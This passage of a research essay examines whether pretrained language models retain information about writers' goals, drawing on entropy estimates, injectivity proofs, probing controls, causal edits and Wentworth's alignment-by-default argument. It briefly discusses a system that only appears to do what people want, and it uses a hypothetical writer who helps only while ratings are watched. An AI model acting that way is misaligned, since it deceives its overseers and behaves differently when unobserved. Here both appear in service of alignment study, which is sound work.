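| OLMo 2 1B | about 4,000 | oscillates |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | about 6,500 | doesn't approach the limit |

Data per parameter fits these four cases better than model size does. But the three families also differ in their data and training methods, so we can't isolate the cause from this table.

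*Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, which uses another measure of entropy, reports a different pattern in language-model pretraining, in which the training steps that reduced the loss alternated between compressing and expanding the activations. The two findings may be compatible, since a long decline can contain many short cycles. No independent group appears to have published a replication of Conklin and colleagues' results.

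### Forty-seven finished models

Conklin and colleagues also placed 75 finished open models on the information plane and found them clustered near the limit and near one another. For 47 of these models, from six families, they compared the measurements with average scores on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, reasoning and instruction-following. They define optimality as the ratio of output information to input information, so a model with a ratio of 1 lies on their limit. The rank correlation with the benchmark average was 0.52 for optimality, −0.38 for input information alone and 0.08 for output information alone.

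The models that best compressed web text, by this measure of optimality, were no better at doing exactly what a user had specified. Optimality had a correlation of only 0.07 with scores on IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model follows instructions about things like word counts and formatting.

The 47 models also provide less evidence than 47 independent models would. Models in the same family have similar designs and training data, and developers who train one part of a model well probably train the rest well too. Nobody has yet changed only a model's optimality to test whether its performance changes with it.

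### The straight-line limit

Whether these models are "optimally compressed" depends on where the limit lies. Conklin and colleagues use the straight line where output information equals input information, which comes from the data-processing inequality. They acknowledge that this line is generally looser than the true bottleneck limit. They could calculate where the true limit levels off for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, but the calculation began to fail for larger ones. They assumed that the limit is a straight line up to where it levels off.

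According to Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, the true limit is curved unless the input completely determines the output. In text, the same words can have many continuations, so some of the gap between a model and the line may be unavoidable. We can't tell from the ratio how much.

By this measure, a model can become more "optimal" by discarding information that is rarely useful, such as what a customer wants. In the earlier example, storing the customer's intention in advance took 1 bit and gained only 0.01 bits of prediction. Suppose a model stores 10 bits, including that one, and gains 8 bits of prediction, for a ratio of 0.8. If it drops the intention, it stores 9 bits and gains 7.99, and its ratio rises to about 0.89.

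The line isn't a strict limit for the quantities that Conklin and colleagues measured. The data-processing inequality requires the activations to depend only on X. With token labels, X is only the current token, but the activations also depend on earlier tokens that help predict the next one. The activations could therefore, in principle, hold more information about the next token than about the current one. Some of the four-token estimates crossed the line, which Conklin and colleagues attributed to sparse data.

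### How much of the information is local?

Conklin and colleagues found that most of the information they measured concerned the current token and the three before it. In the 1-billion model, a larger share of the information concerned the current token, and a smaller share concerned its neighbours, than in the larger versions. Among the 47 finished models, those with a larger share of information about neighbouring tokens tended to score better on the benchmarks.

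If a customer says what she wants in her first paragraph, a four-token label from her fifth will often not include it. Her wish would then belong to what Conklin and colleagues call the residual, the part that their labels don't explain. They suggest that the residual reflects finer distinctions from the rest of the 512-token passage, but they had too little data to break it down. Some of the residual must also come from the estimator, which spreads every activation over several reference directions even when the full context is known.

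Sparse data could distort the split in the other direction, making the share of local information too high. If a sequence of four tokens occurs only once in the sample, it identifies the passage it came from. The estimator then credits those four tokens with everything the activations hold at that point, including anything the model carried over from several paragraphs earlier.

The same problem pushes optimality towards 1. If every label occurred only once, the calculations for the preceding and following tokens would use the same one-token groups and give the same result. Conklin and colleagues did find ratios closer to 1 with wider labels, which they attribute to the similarity between preceding and following text. They also report that estimates for up to three tokens stabilise by about 5,000 passages. The main correlation of 0.52 uses token labels, where the problem is smallest.

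### Preference information

Conklin and colleagues also applied the estimator to Tulu, a dataset in which each prompt comes with two replies, one preferred and one rejected. The label is whether the reply was preferred, and preference information is how much that label reveals about the activations. Its correlation with the benchmark average across the 47 models was 0.76, the highest of any measure they tried. Its correlation with IFEval was 0.39.

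The higher correlation is not evidence that pretraining preserves human preferences. Conklin and colleagues point out that the preferred replies in Tulu are often more relevant or more correct. A model that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones would tend to hold more preference information and do better on exams, whether or not it represented what any particular person wanted. Differences in style or vocabulary between preferred and rejected replies could also contribute, because they would shift the average activations.

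A low value wouldn't prove that a preference is missing, either. Suppose that a yes-or-no preference shifts an activation vector of length 1 by 0.1 in one direction for yes and the opposite direction for no. With the paper's approximate formula for the temperature, the estimator would give the preference a value of about 0.01 on its scale, or roughly 0.07 bits. The preference carries 1 bit, and a probe trained to find that direction might recover nearly all of it. The estimator might therefore have given very low values for the hopes that Kwon's probes decoded from pretrained models.

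Conklin and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma models from before and after post-training. The post-trained Llama models consistently contained more preference information, but among the Gemma models, only the most recent generation, Gemma 3, showed a consistent increase. Input information for ordinary web text changed little, so they suggested that pretraining does the broad compression and post-training changes what the compressed representations contain.

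Conklin's essay accompanying the paper goes further than the paper itself, saying that post-training changes the target Y from the next token to the replies people prefer, so information useful only for continuing raw text "gets pushed out". The Llama results fit the idea that preference information increases, but input information changes only slightly, which gives little sign that the model loses much else. Bhatia calls the effect of post-training an open question, which Conklin and Hosking are studying in their next work.

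An increase in preference information after post-training also doesn't show how much pretraining had discarded. The pretrained model may have lacked the information, or held it in directions that the estimator barely detects until post-training strengthens them. Conklin and colleagues tracked n-gram information across the OLMo 2 checkpoints, but reported preference information only for finished pretrained and post-trained models. Measuring preference information at the same checkpoints could show whether it falls during the compression phase.

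## Is the unneeded information erased, or only hard to read out?

When Conklin and colleagues' measure of input information fell late in the pretraining of OLMo 2, the activations may have lost part of the text, or they may have kept it in a form that the estimator barely detects. A low estimate of how many bits a model's activations hold therefore doesn't prove that information is gone. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to recover a customer's wishes with a probe or further training.

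### Different prompts give different activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, no two prompts give a transformer language model the same final activations at the last token. This property is called injectivity. The proof assumes that developers draw the model's starting weights at random from a continuous distribution, then train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

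The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. The parts of a transformer are smooth enough that this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. At least one choice of weights separates the prompts, so the function can't be zero for all weights. For example, if the prompts differ in an early token, one component can copy that token's identity to the last position.

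Random starting weights therefore have no chance of landing on the set where the two prompts collide. Training doesn't lead there either, because a training step doesn't map a region of possible weights that has volume onto a set with zero volume. The result holds for all pairs of prompts up to a given length at once, because there are finitely many of them. Exceptions need deliberate choices, such as giving two tokens identical starting vectors or rounding the activations.

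Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no collisions in any model. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision, and the closest pair in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.62 apart. They then recovered prompts from the activations at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small. Their algorithm works through the prompt in order, trying candidates for each token until one reproduces the activations at that position. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for it to future work.

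In Shannon's terms, then, the last token's activations Z hold all the information in the context X. Their information about a writer's goal G, I(G;Z), equals I(G;X), the most that the data-processing inequality allows. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing".

But the theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so injectivity is not evidence that pretraining preserved anything about people. The theorem also concerns only information in the context. If the weights never stored the fact that guests bring presents to baby showers, a perfect copy of the customer's message in the activations won't supply it.

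### Exact recovery and coarse compression

The theorem guarantees that two prompts have different activations, but the difference may be tiny. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proved that if the activations for a set of prompts are all at least a distance m apart, they remain distinct when each is disturbed by less than m/2. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, rounding each activation to 8 bits caused no collisions, while rounding to 4 bits caused a few, mostly in deeper layers. This is compatible with Nikolaou and colleagues' finding of no collisions with 4-bit weights, because rounding the weights produces a slightly different network, whereas rounding the activations can merge neighbouring points.

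Von Strauss also found that, among the least separated pairs, the distance per differing token shrank as prompts grew longer. Part of this decrease is arithmetic, because longer prompts differ in more tokens and the ratio therefore falls even if the distance stays the same. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance in GPT-2 Small levelled off as prompts grew longer.

Exact recovery and coarse compression can both hold, even for a single number. Suppose an activation is 0.300001 for a customer with a late order who wants a refund, 0.300002 for one who wants to know where the parcel is, and close to 0.7 for anyone whose order has arrived. Comparing exact values recovers what each customer wants. An estimator that sorts the activation into ten equal bins finds information only about whether the order has arrived. Random noise of about 0.01 would hide what the customer wants from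 any readout method.

The estimators behind the claims of compression are similarly coarse because they use a limited number of bins or reference directions. A falling estimate therefore means that some distinctions have become small on the estimator's scale. The model might still use those distinctions, since later layers can amplify small differences.

### Reading what a question didn't ask about

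Ordinary probes would seldom find unneeded information if it survived only as differences in the sixth decimal place. Researchers at Apple tested this in *What do your logits know?* with three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B), which take images as well as text. They showed each model an image and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" Some images were computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects, and others were photographs. The answer takes one bit, and most of the image is irrelevant to it.

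They trained probes on three kinds of representation. The residual stream is the running set of activations to which each layer adds its result. Intermediate projections, which they obtained with a tool called a tuned lens, convert each layer's residual stream into provisional scores for "yes" and "no". Logits are the model's final scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, from which it computes probabilities. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B with linear probes were as follows:

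| What the probe reads | Colour of the object asked about | Its size | Average error in the number of other objects | Whether a photo includes a person, when the question is about something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 | 50% |
| Residual stream, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 | 94% |
| Intermediate "yes" and "no" scores | 62% | 81% | 1.13 | 75% |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 | 50% |
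| Top 70 to 80 logits | 85% | 81% | 1.27 | 73% |

Probes could read the object's colour and size from the larger sets of logits even when the question didn't mention them, though less accurately than when it did. The top two logits held little information beyond the answer and signs of blur or noise in the image. When the probes were given only the top 20 logits, as some commercial services allow, they predicted whether a person was present with at most 62% accuracy in any of the three models.

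The paper somewhat overstates its case when it describes the residual stream as an "oracle" that retains everything about the scene. For two of the four kinds of background attribute, linear probes on the residual stream were right only 56% to 67% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. If the activations still distinguish the images, injectivity implies that some other decoder could do better than these linear probes.

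These results count against the idea that a model erases whatever its next answer doesn't need, but they are weaker evidence about goals. Representing a person in a photo can help a model that also has to write captions and answer follow-up questions. The person is also visible, whereas a model must often infer what a customer wants.

### Usable information

Shannon's measure counts a scrambled wish in full, however hard it is to decode. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a class of readers, V. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average loss that any reader in V can achieve when predicting Y from nothing, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest when predicting it from X. The usable information, or V-information, is

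I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The readers must be able to ignore X, so the result is never negative. If V includes every possible reader, the result equals the mutual information.

Suppose a shop records a customer's wish as 1 for a refund and 0 for tracking, with both equally common. To encrypt the wish, the shop tosses a coin to choose a key of 0 or 1 and writes the key down. It then writes a second digit, which is the same as the wish if the key is 0 and the opposite if the key is 1. The pairs 00 and 11 mean tracking, and 01 and 10 mean a refund. The two digits together determine the wish, so they contain the full bit of Shannon information about it.

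A linear probe multiplies each digit by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. No choice of weights separates 01 and 10 from 00 and 11, so the best probe gives every pair a probability of one half. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without the digits, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A reader that can check whether the digits are equal has a loss of 0, so the usable information for that reader is 1 bit.

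Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a standard encryption method. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover the message, so the encrypted version has as much Shannon information about any topic as the original. But even a strong reader with realistic computing power and no secret key gets almost no usable information until someone decrypts the message. Processing can therefore create usable information, although the data-processing inequality rules this out for Shannon information. The layers of a language model may also create usable information when they turn scattered hints in a message into a direction that a simple probe can read.

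A probe's loss on new examples estimates usable information, meaning the information that probes of its type can extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that this can be low even when the total information is high, if the encoding is strongly nonlinear. Whether an assistant acts on a customer's wish depends on what its later layers can extract with their current weights. If the question is whether post-training could make it act on that wish, every weight setting that such training could reach is relevant. A linear probe only roughly approximates what the model can extract in either case.

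### Structure that a limited observer can learn

Usable information concerns one chosen property, while *From Entropy to Epiplexity* applies a similar idea to a whole dataset. It considers every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and selects the one that minimises the program's length in bits plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The program's length is the dataset's epiplexity, S_T, and the average encoding length is its time-bounded entropy, H_T. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to that observer.

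A list of random order numbers has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a short program that treats every digit as equally likely predicts them as well as any other program. For any observer with a realistic time limit, the same is true of the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator.

The simplest way to estimate epiplexity is to train a model and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per token over the first million tokens and then stays level, the estimate is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or one million bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, who proposed the measure, also describe a more rigorous method, which usually gives a lower figure. Neither method separates structure that concerns people's goals from grammar or spelling, so a corpus could have high epiplexity and still teach a model little about what its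 users want.

### Control tasks and untrained models

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) observes that if a representation loses no information, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Given the later injectivity theorem, this applies to almost every transformer. A successful probe may have found the property in the activations or computed most of it itself.

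Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to tell these cases apart. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. The labels follow no general rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a large hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and hardly changed accuracy on the real task.

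*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind this measure. Its own method scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random labels depend on the identity of each word, which activations do represent, so high accuracy on these labels can reflect the activations as well as the power of the probe.

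A control probe also has to be able to use any shortcut that the real probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it answer correctly without that reasoning. Activations from earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To account for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes outperformed the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A comparable control for customers' wishes would shuffle the labels among messages that share a topic and telltale words such as "refund".

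Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model is another useful baseline. The untrained network still passes on the identity of each word, and a probe can learn a good deal from that. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, point out that probes are often only slightly more accurate on pretrained models than on randomly initialized ones. A claim that pretraining preserved something should therefore rest on how much better the probe does on the pretrained model than on the untrained one.

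### Description-length probing

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure how hard the information was to extract. Voita and Titov count the bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the probe's weights and then whatever the probe gets wrong. In another, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both sides retrain the probe after each block. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe learns it early and the later blocks take few bits.

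Voita and Titov repeated the comparison between real and random part-of-speech labels. In one layer of ELMo, accuracy was 97.5% for the real labels and 91.9% for the random ones, which look fairly close. But the real labels took 85 kilobits to send, and the random ones took 470. The version with blocks gave 96 and 515 kilobits. The kilobit figures changed less than accuracy did when Voita and Titov altered the size of the probe.

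For a yes-or-no wish, a short code would mean that the probe can learn a simple rule from few examples to predict the wish from the activations. Such a rule is probably also easier for later training to use, though the experiments on parts of speech didn't test that.

### Removal tests and causal edits

None of these methods shows whether the model uses what a probe finds. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to locate the directions that carry a property, removed them from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed. How well a probe could read a property poorly predicted how much the model depended on it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in Qwen3 14B. Probes often identified a word's category,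 but changing the directions they found only weakly affected the model's predictions.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features twice, once by how heavily the probe weighted them and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 16 features in each ranking had only two in common.

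Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. The gap between the first two results is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. On statements they kept out of the ranking, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The features that were important mainly to the probe still had some effect on the model.

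A removal test can make a property look less important than it is if the removal is incomplete, or more important if the removal damages other information. Deleting every direction that a linear probe can use would not remove the encrypted wish in the example above, and a network that compares the two digits could still use it. According to Tiwari and colleagues, later work requires a removal to be complete, leaving no trace of the property, and selective, leaving everything else intact.

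In a causal edit, researchers replace one value of a property with another and check whether the model's output changes to match, as they did with the board in a model trained on Othello games. In one common version, they run the model on two inputs, copy the part of the activations thought to hold the property from one run into the other, and compare the output with what a proposed algorithm predicts. This is stronger evidence than removing the property, because the algorithm predicts a particular new output rather than just some change.

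Even so, the result depends on how freely researchers may choose what to copy. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with unrestricted nonlinear maps from activations to variables, such edits can match any network to any algorithm, under fairly weak conditions that include injectivity. Their maps scored perfectly even on language models with random weights, in a task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence. As pretraining progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. Causal edits therefore need a limit on complexity and an untrained baseline, just as probes do. Kwon's edit was simple, since it added a single direction, but it wasn't selective. In two models it also suppressed criticism that senders had asked for.

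### What a probing result must show

A result supports the claim that pretraining preserved information about a goal if:

- the probe works on wordings and topics absent from its training, where a classifier that only counts words fails;
- it clearly outperforms the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, and a control with labels shuffled among messages that share the likely shortcut;
- it needs few examples or a short code, so the activations and not the probe supply most of the structure.

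A result supports the claim that a model discarded such information if:

- people or a stronger model can infer the goal from the same text;
- linear and moderately nonlinear probes fail at every layer and token position, with enough data to detect another property that is about as subtle;
- the same probes succeed at an earlier layer or an earlier checkpoint, because a failure throughout may mean that the model never worked out the goal.

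Because injectivity means that different inputs produce different internal states, "discarded" can only mean that readout methods of the kind tested can no longer use the information. To show that a preserved goal guides behaviour, researchers also need to make a simple, selective edit that changes the model's replies in the predicted direction.

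## Does predicting what people write require representing what they want?

A probe or an edit tests for one goal in one model. Some researchers argue more generally that people's goals affect what they write, so a model that predicts their writing well enough must represent those goals. If the argument holds, we should expect any sufficiently good model to represent what customers want, even without probing it.

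### Alignment by default

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, makes this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). The essay is about systems trained to predict data of any kind. Applied to text, it has four steps:

1. People write to get things they want, so their goals affect their words.
2. A model that predicts the words well enough must track what causes them, so it must contain people's goals in some form.
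3. No real model has room for every detail of those causes, so it has to rely on summaries.
4. The most useful summaries of the world are much the same for any mind that predicts it, so a model's summary of a person should resemble the one people use, including the person's values.

Wentworth treats the second step as almost trivial. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict whatever they wrote, so it would contain their values just as their bodies do. But nobody could find the values in the simulation without knowing which patterns of molecules amount to a value. Wentworth calls this missing piece the embedding. So although the simulation would hold all the Shannon information about people's values, a simple probe could use almost none of it.

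The last two steps are about whether real models have a simple embedding, such as a single neuron or a direction in the activations. Wentworth's main evidence is that neural networks of various designs, trained for prediction on various data, have simple embeddings of trees, which are also very complicated. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

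An AI that represents human values would still need further training to act on them. The data developers collect about what people want is only a proxy for those values. Wentworth hopes that a system with a simple embedding of human values would use it to do well on the proxy, rather than learn to model how the developers collected the data. The data would have to be good enough for the system to do better by using the real values, but too noisy for it to learn the collection process, and he warns that such data may not exist. He thinks the most likely failure is a system that only appears to do what people want, because developers keep the systems that look right to them.

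He gave this further step a 10% to 20% chance of working if the simple embedding exists. That puts the whole path at about 10%, and he suggested perhaps half that in the long term. So most of his doubt was about getting a system to use human values rather than to represent them.

### Natural abstractions

Wentworth expects summaries to converge because of what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he divides it into three claims: many kinds of minds in our world will arrive at roughly the same concepts, people mostly use these concepts already, and these concepts mostly consist of information that matters at a distance.

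The third claim rests on his telephone theorem, which applies to worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours. According to the theorem, information can matter far away only if it passes from neighbour to neighbour without loss, and noise wipes out the rest. For example, a water bottle contains a huge number of particles, but six numbers for its position and orientation cover most of what matters to someone across the room.

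A customer's wish to have a present arrive by Saturday seems to be information of this kind. It affects her first message, her answer to the shop's reply, and her complaint if the parcel is late. Her passing thoughts while typing the first message probably don't affect her later messages.

The telephone theorem doesn't guarantee that the surviving information is compact. Wentworth used to assume it would be in practice, but he has since accepted that this may not be true in general. What survives from a person's mind into her later messages could be a long list of particulars rather than a short list of values. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lang, Chan and Jenner formally proved the theorem but criticised the research programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

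*Natural Latents* (2025) gives exact conditions under which two predictors must share a concept. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observable things but may explain them with different hidden variables. If each person's variable accounts for everything the two observables have in common (mediation), and Alice's can also be worked out from either observable alone (redundancy), then Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's.

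To see why, suppose the observables are two emails from a customer, each enough on its own to show whether she wants a refund. For any fixed value of Bob's variable, the emails vary independently, because his variable accounts for everything they share. But they always agree about the refund. Two things that vary independently can always agree only if neither varies, so Bob's variable must determine whether she wants one.

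Many goals don't meet the redundancy condition. The customer in the opening example mentions the baby shower only in her second sentence, and nobody could work out her deadline from the first. The theorem also assumes that the two predictors agree about the observables, but a language model's predictions of what a customer will write next only approximately match a human reader's.

### Things people care about

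*Alignment By Default* compares a person's values to the branching pattern of a tree, which is a property of a natural object. The essay gave a 70% chance that human values are natural abstractions. Wentworth later explained that he meant the things people care about, which he calls the inputs to their values, and he raised that estimate to at least 85%. He is less certain about values themselves, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. This clarification considerably weakens the essay's original claim.

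A model that answers a shop's customers needs both general concepts and information about what each customer wants. Almost any reader of the shop's emails would need the concepts "parcel", "refund" and "Saturday". Whether a particular customer would rather have a refund today than a parcel on Monday is a fact about her, and another customer with the same concepts might choose differently.

Shared concepts would still help. Wentworth points out in the interview that people care about things like trees and windows, and hardly ever about quantum fields. Someone trying to learn a person's values could therefore ignore nearly all possible preferences.

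### The pointing problem

Even if a model contains someone's values, researchers or developers would have to identify those values before using them. In *The Pointers Problem*, also from 2020, Wentworth argues that it isn't clear what identifying them would mean. People's values concern things in their own picture of the world, such as a sister's happiness, which they infer and never observe directly. The pointing problem is to determine which variables in another model, or which things in the world, correspond to these inferred things.

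People can care about things that don't exist. Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, for example, even if there are no ghosts. When the thing does exist, people usually care about how it really is, not how it looks to them. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She would rank a world low if its pictures showed mass graves, but she might not notice killings that nobody had photographed. The AI could conclude that she objects only to seeing the killings.

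Researchers who train probes face a small version of this problem. Suppose they label messages by whether the customer wants a refund, and find a direction in the activations that predicts the label. That direction might represent what customers want, what they say they want, or what someone labelling the messages would think they want. In ordinary messages these coincide, so the researchers couldn't tell from high accuracy which one they had found. Wentworth adds that nobody knows what kind of mathematical object to look for in the case of values in general, so researchers might not recognise a simple embedding even if they saw it.

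### Language models as models of agents

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applies the idea directly to text. He uses the belief-desire-intention model from philosophy to describe how a corpus arises. A writer has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. These lead the writer to form an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces the words.

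Andreas claims that models trained on such text sometimes infer partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions when predicting the next word. He also claims that these representations affect the text the models generate, much as a writer's real beliefs, desires and intentions affect what they write. He doesn't claim that a language model has a coherent set of beliefs or goals of its own.

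Andreas illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and a third believe both. Each article is a list of ten statements that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote them. After five tokens, a linear probe on the activations identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. That is about the best possible accuracy if the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one statement, because one in sixteen authors who believe both sets would draw all five statements from the same set by chance. The activations therefore held practically everything that the text revealed about the author.

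When Andreas started the network from the average activations for articles by the first type of author, 89% of the articles it generated contained only the beliefs of that type.

The encyclopedia is an easy case because the type of author affects every statement. The best-known example from real text is also an easy case. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, though the network was never given star ratings. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. Whether a reviewer means to praise or condemn a product influences a large share of the words in a review, so representing that intent reduces the prediction loss by many bits.

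Andreas also discusses an experiment on desires. Lin and colleagues asked a model questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. The model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith who wanted to be truthful, and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts about the questions, so the difference must come from what they implied about the person answering. That could be the person's goal, as Andreas suggests, or how much the person knows.

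He is cautious about generalizing from such results, because the experiments cover only a narrow range of what people want, all in English, and training doesn't force a model to infer the right hidden causes. A customer who asks when her parcel will arrive may want it soon, or she may be going away and want it late. She would ask the same question either way, so training on text alone teaches a model to distinguish the two desires only if something else in the text depends on the difference.

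### Causal states

That condition can be stated exactly in terms of the causal states mentioned earlier. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield put two pasts x and x′ in the same causal state if

P(future | x) = P(future | x′) for every possible future.

A causal state records, in their words, "every difference (about the past) that makes a difference (to the future)". They prove that any summary that predicts equally well must make at least the same distinctions, because merging pasts that lead to different predictions raises the average loss.

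The definition concerns pasts, which a model can see, whereas goals are hidden. To connect them, let g stand for a possible goal. An ideal predictor's probability for a future is an average over goals:

P(future | x) = Σ P(g | x) × P(future | g, x), summed over all goals g.

Suppose two goals lead to the same future text in every context that occurs. Their terms in the sum then have the same second factor, so the prediction depends on their combined probability, not on how it is divided between them. A perfect predictor therefore needs to distinguish two goals only if they lead to different future text in some context that occurs.

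This rule is stricter than the argument from causes. Even if a goal caused every word a person wrote, perfect prediction may not require representing it separately from another goal that would have caused the same words.

Because causal states compare whole futures, the rule counts two goals as different even if the choice between them changes only one word several pages later. But a language model doesn't have to be perfect, and by the excess-loss bound, losing such a distinction raises its loss by no more than the distinction's predictive value. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds causal states at all, and researchers have run them on artificial sequences whose hidden states they know.

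### Any circumstances, or only those that arise

The restriction to "some context that occurs" is important because someone's goal is usually taken to determine what they would do in many circumstances, including ones that never happen. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) defines a model for each case. A model of the agent predicts what someone would do under any sequence of observations, while a joint model predicts the observations and actions that occur when that agent interacts with a particular environment.

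They use an example environment to show how much such models can differ in size. A hidden coin lies heads or tails. At each step, an agent either tosses it or leaves it alone, then gets a reading that is sometimes wrong. If the error rate is 10%, one reading of heads after a toss makes heads 90% likely. If the agent then leaves the coin alone, a second reading of heads raises this to 98.8% and a third to 99.9%. An agent could leave the coin alone forever, so a model that covers every possible choice needs infinitely many states.

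The agent in the example, however, never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row, so five states are enough to predict everything that happens. Baltieri and colleagues also define a support-restricted model of the coin, which covers only the choices this agent might make. It has six states, and the sixth is a "sink" for questions about choices the agent never makes.

They prove that the joint model always determines the support-restricted models of the environment and the agent. A perfect model of what happens is therefore enough to tell how an agent acts in the situations that arise, but not necessarily how it would act in others.

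A pretraining corpus records what people encountered and what they wrote in response. Next-token loss therefore scores a model on how well it predicts the two together. It rewards learning what a person would do in any circumstances only to the extent that this helps with the circumstances the corpus records.

### Two writers who never differ

Suppose Mara and Tom answer emails at a shop's help desk. Mara wants to solve customers' problems. Tom wants customers to give him high ratings. Every customer in the corpus can rate the reply, and helpful replies get high ratings, so Mara and Tom write the same replies with the same probabilities. Their replies would differ if the rating system stopped working, but that never happens in the corpus.

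| Situation | Share of the corpus | Chance that Mara traces a lost parcel | Chance that Tom traces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer can rate the reply | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| The rating system is down | 0% | 90% | 10% |

A model can predict every reply in this corpus perfectly without representing any difference between the two goals. If Mara and Tom sign their emails, the model may have to track who is writing to predict the signature, but nothing in the corpus connects either name with a goal. A larger model or a longer context wouldn't help, because the text contains no information about which of them wants ratings.

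A model that covered the agents in all circumstances would need to distinguish Mara from Tom. A support-restricted model would send a question about the outage to the sink, but a language model has no sink. When asked what Tom will do in an outage, it still assigns probabilities to every possible reply. Those probabilities depend on what it learned from other text and on how training happened to generalise, and next-token loss on this corpus can't correct them.

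Even if the rating system is down for only one reply in a million, a perfect predictor has to learn that the signature matters in that case. For that reply, knowing whether Mara or Tom is writing reduces the loss on predicting whether the reply traces the parcel by about 0.53 bits, but only by roughly half a millionth of a bit when averaged over all replies.

Real corpora are far more varied than this one. They contain stories about people who chase ratings, and perhaps complaints about employees who stopped caring once nobody was checking. A model could learn from these what someone with Tom's goal does during an outage. But because Tom's and Mara's emails are alike, the model would still have no basis for applying that knowledge to Tom and not to Mara.

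Few pairs of people are this similar, but gaps of this kind are common. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth gives the example of a person who cares about strangers whose lives she will never affect. Even if she is perfectly rational, her choices can't show how much she values their happiness. Her writing can provide more evidence than her choices, since she can write that she cares, but someone who didn't care might write the same thing. de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* uses the term "value generalization problem" for predicting the rest of a person's values from a limited sample of behaviour. A model can solve this problem only if the values people reveal are good evidence of their other values.

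### Alien concepts

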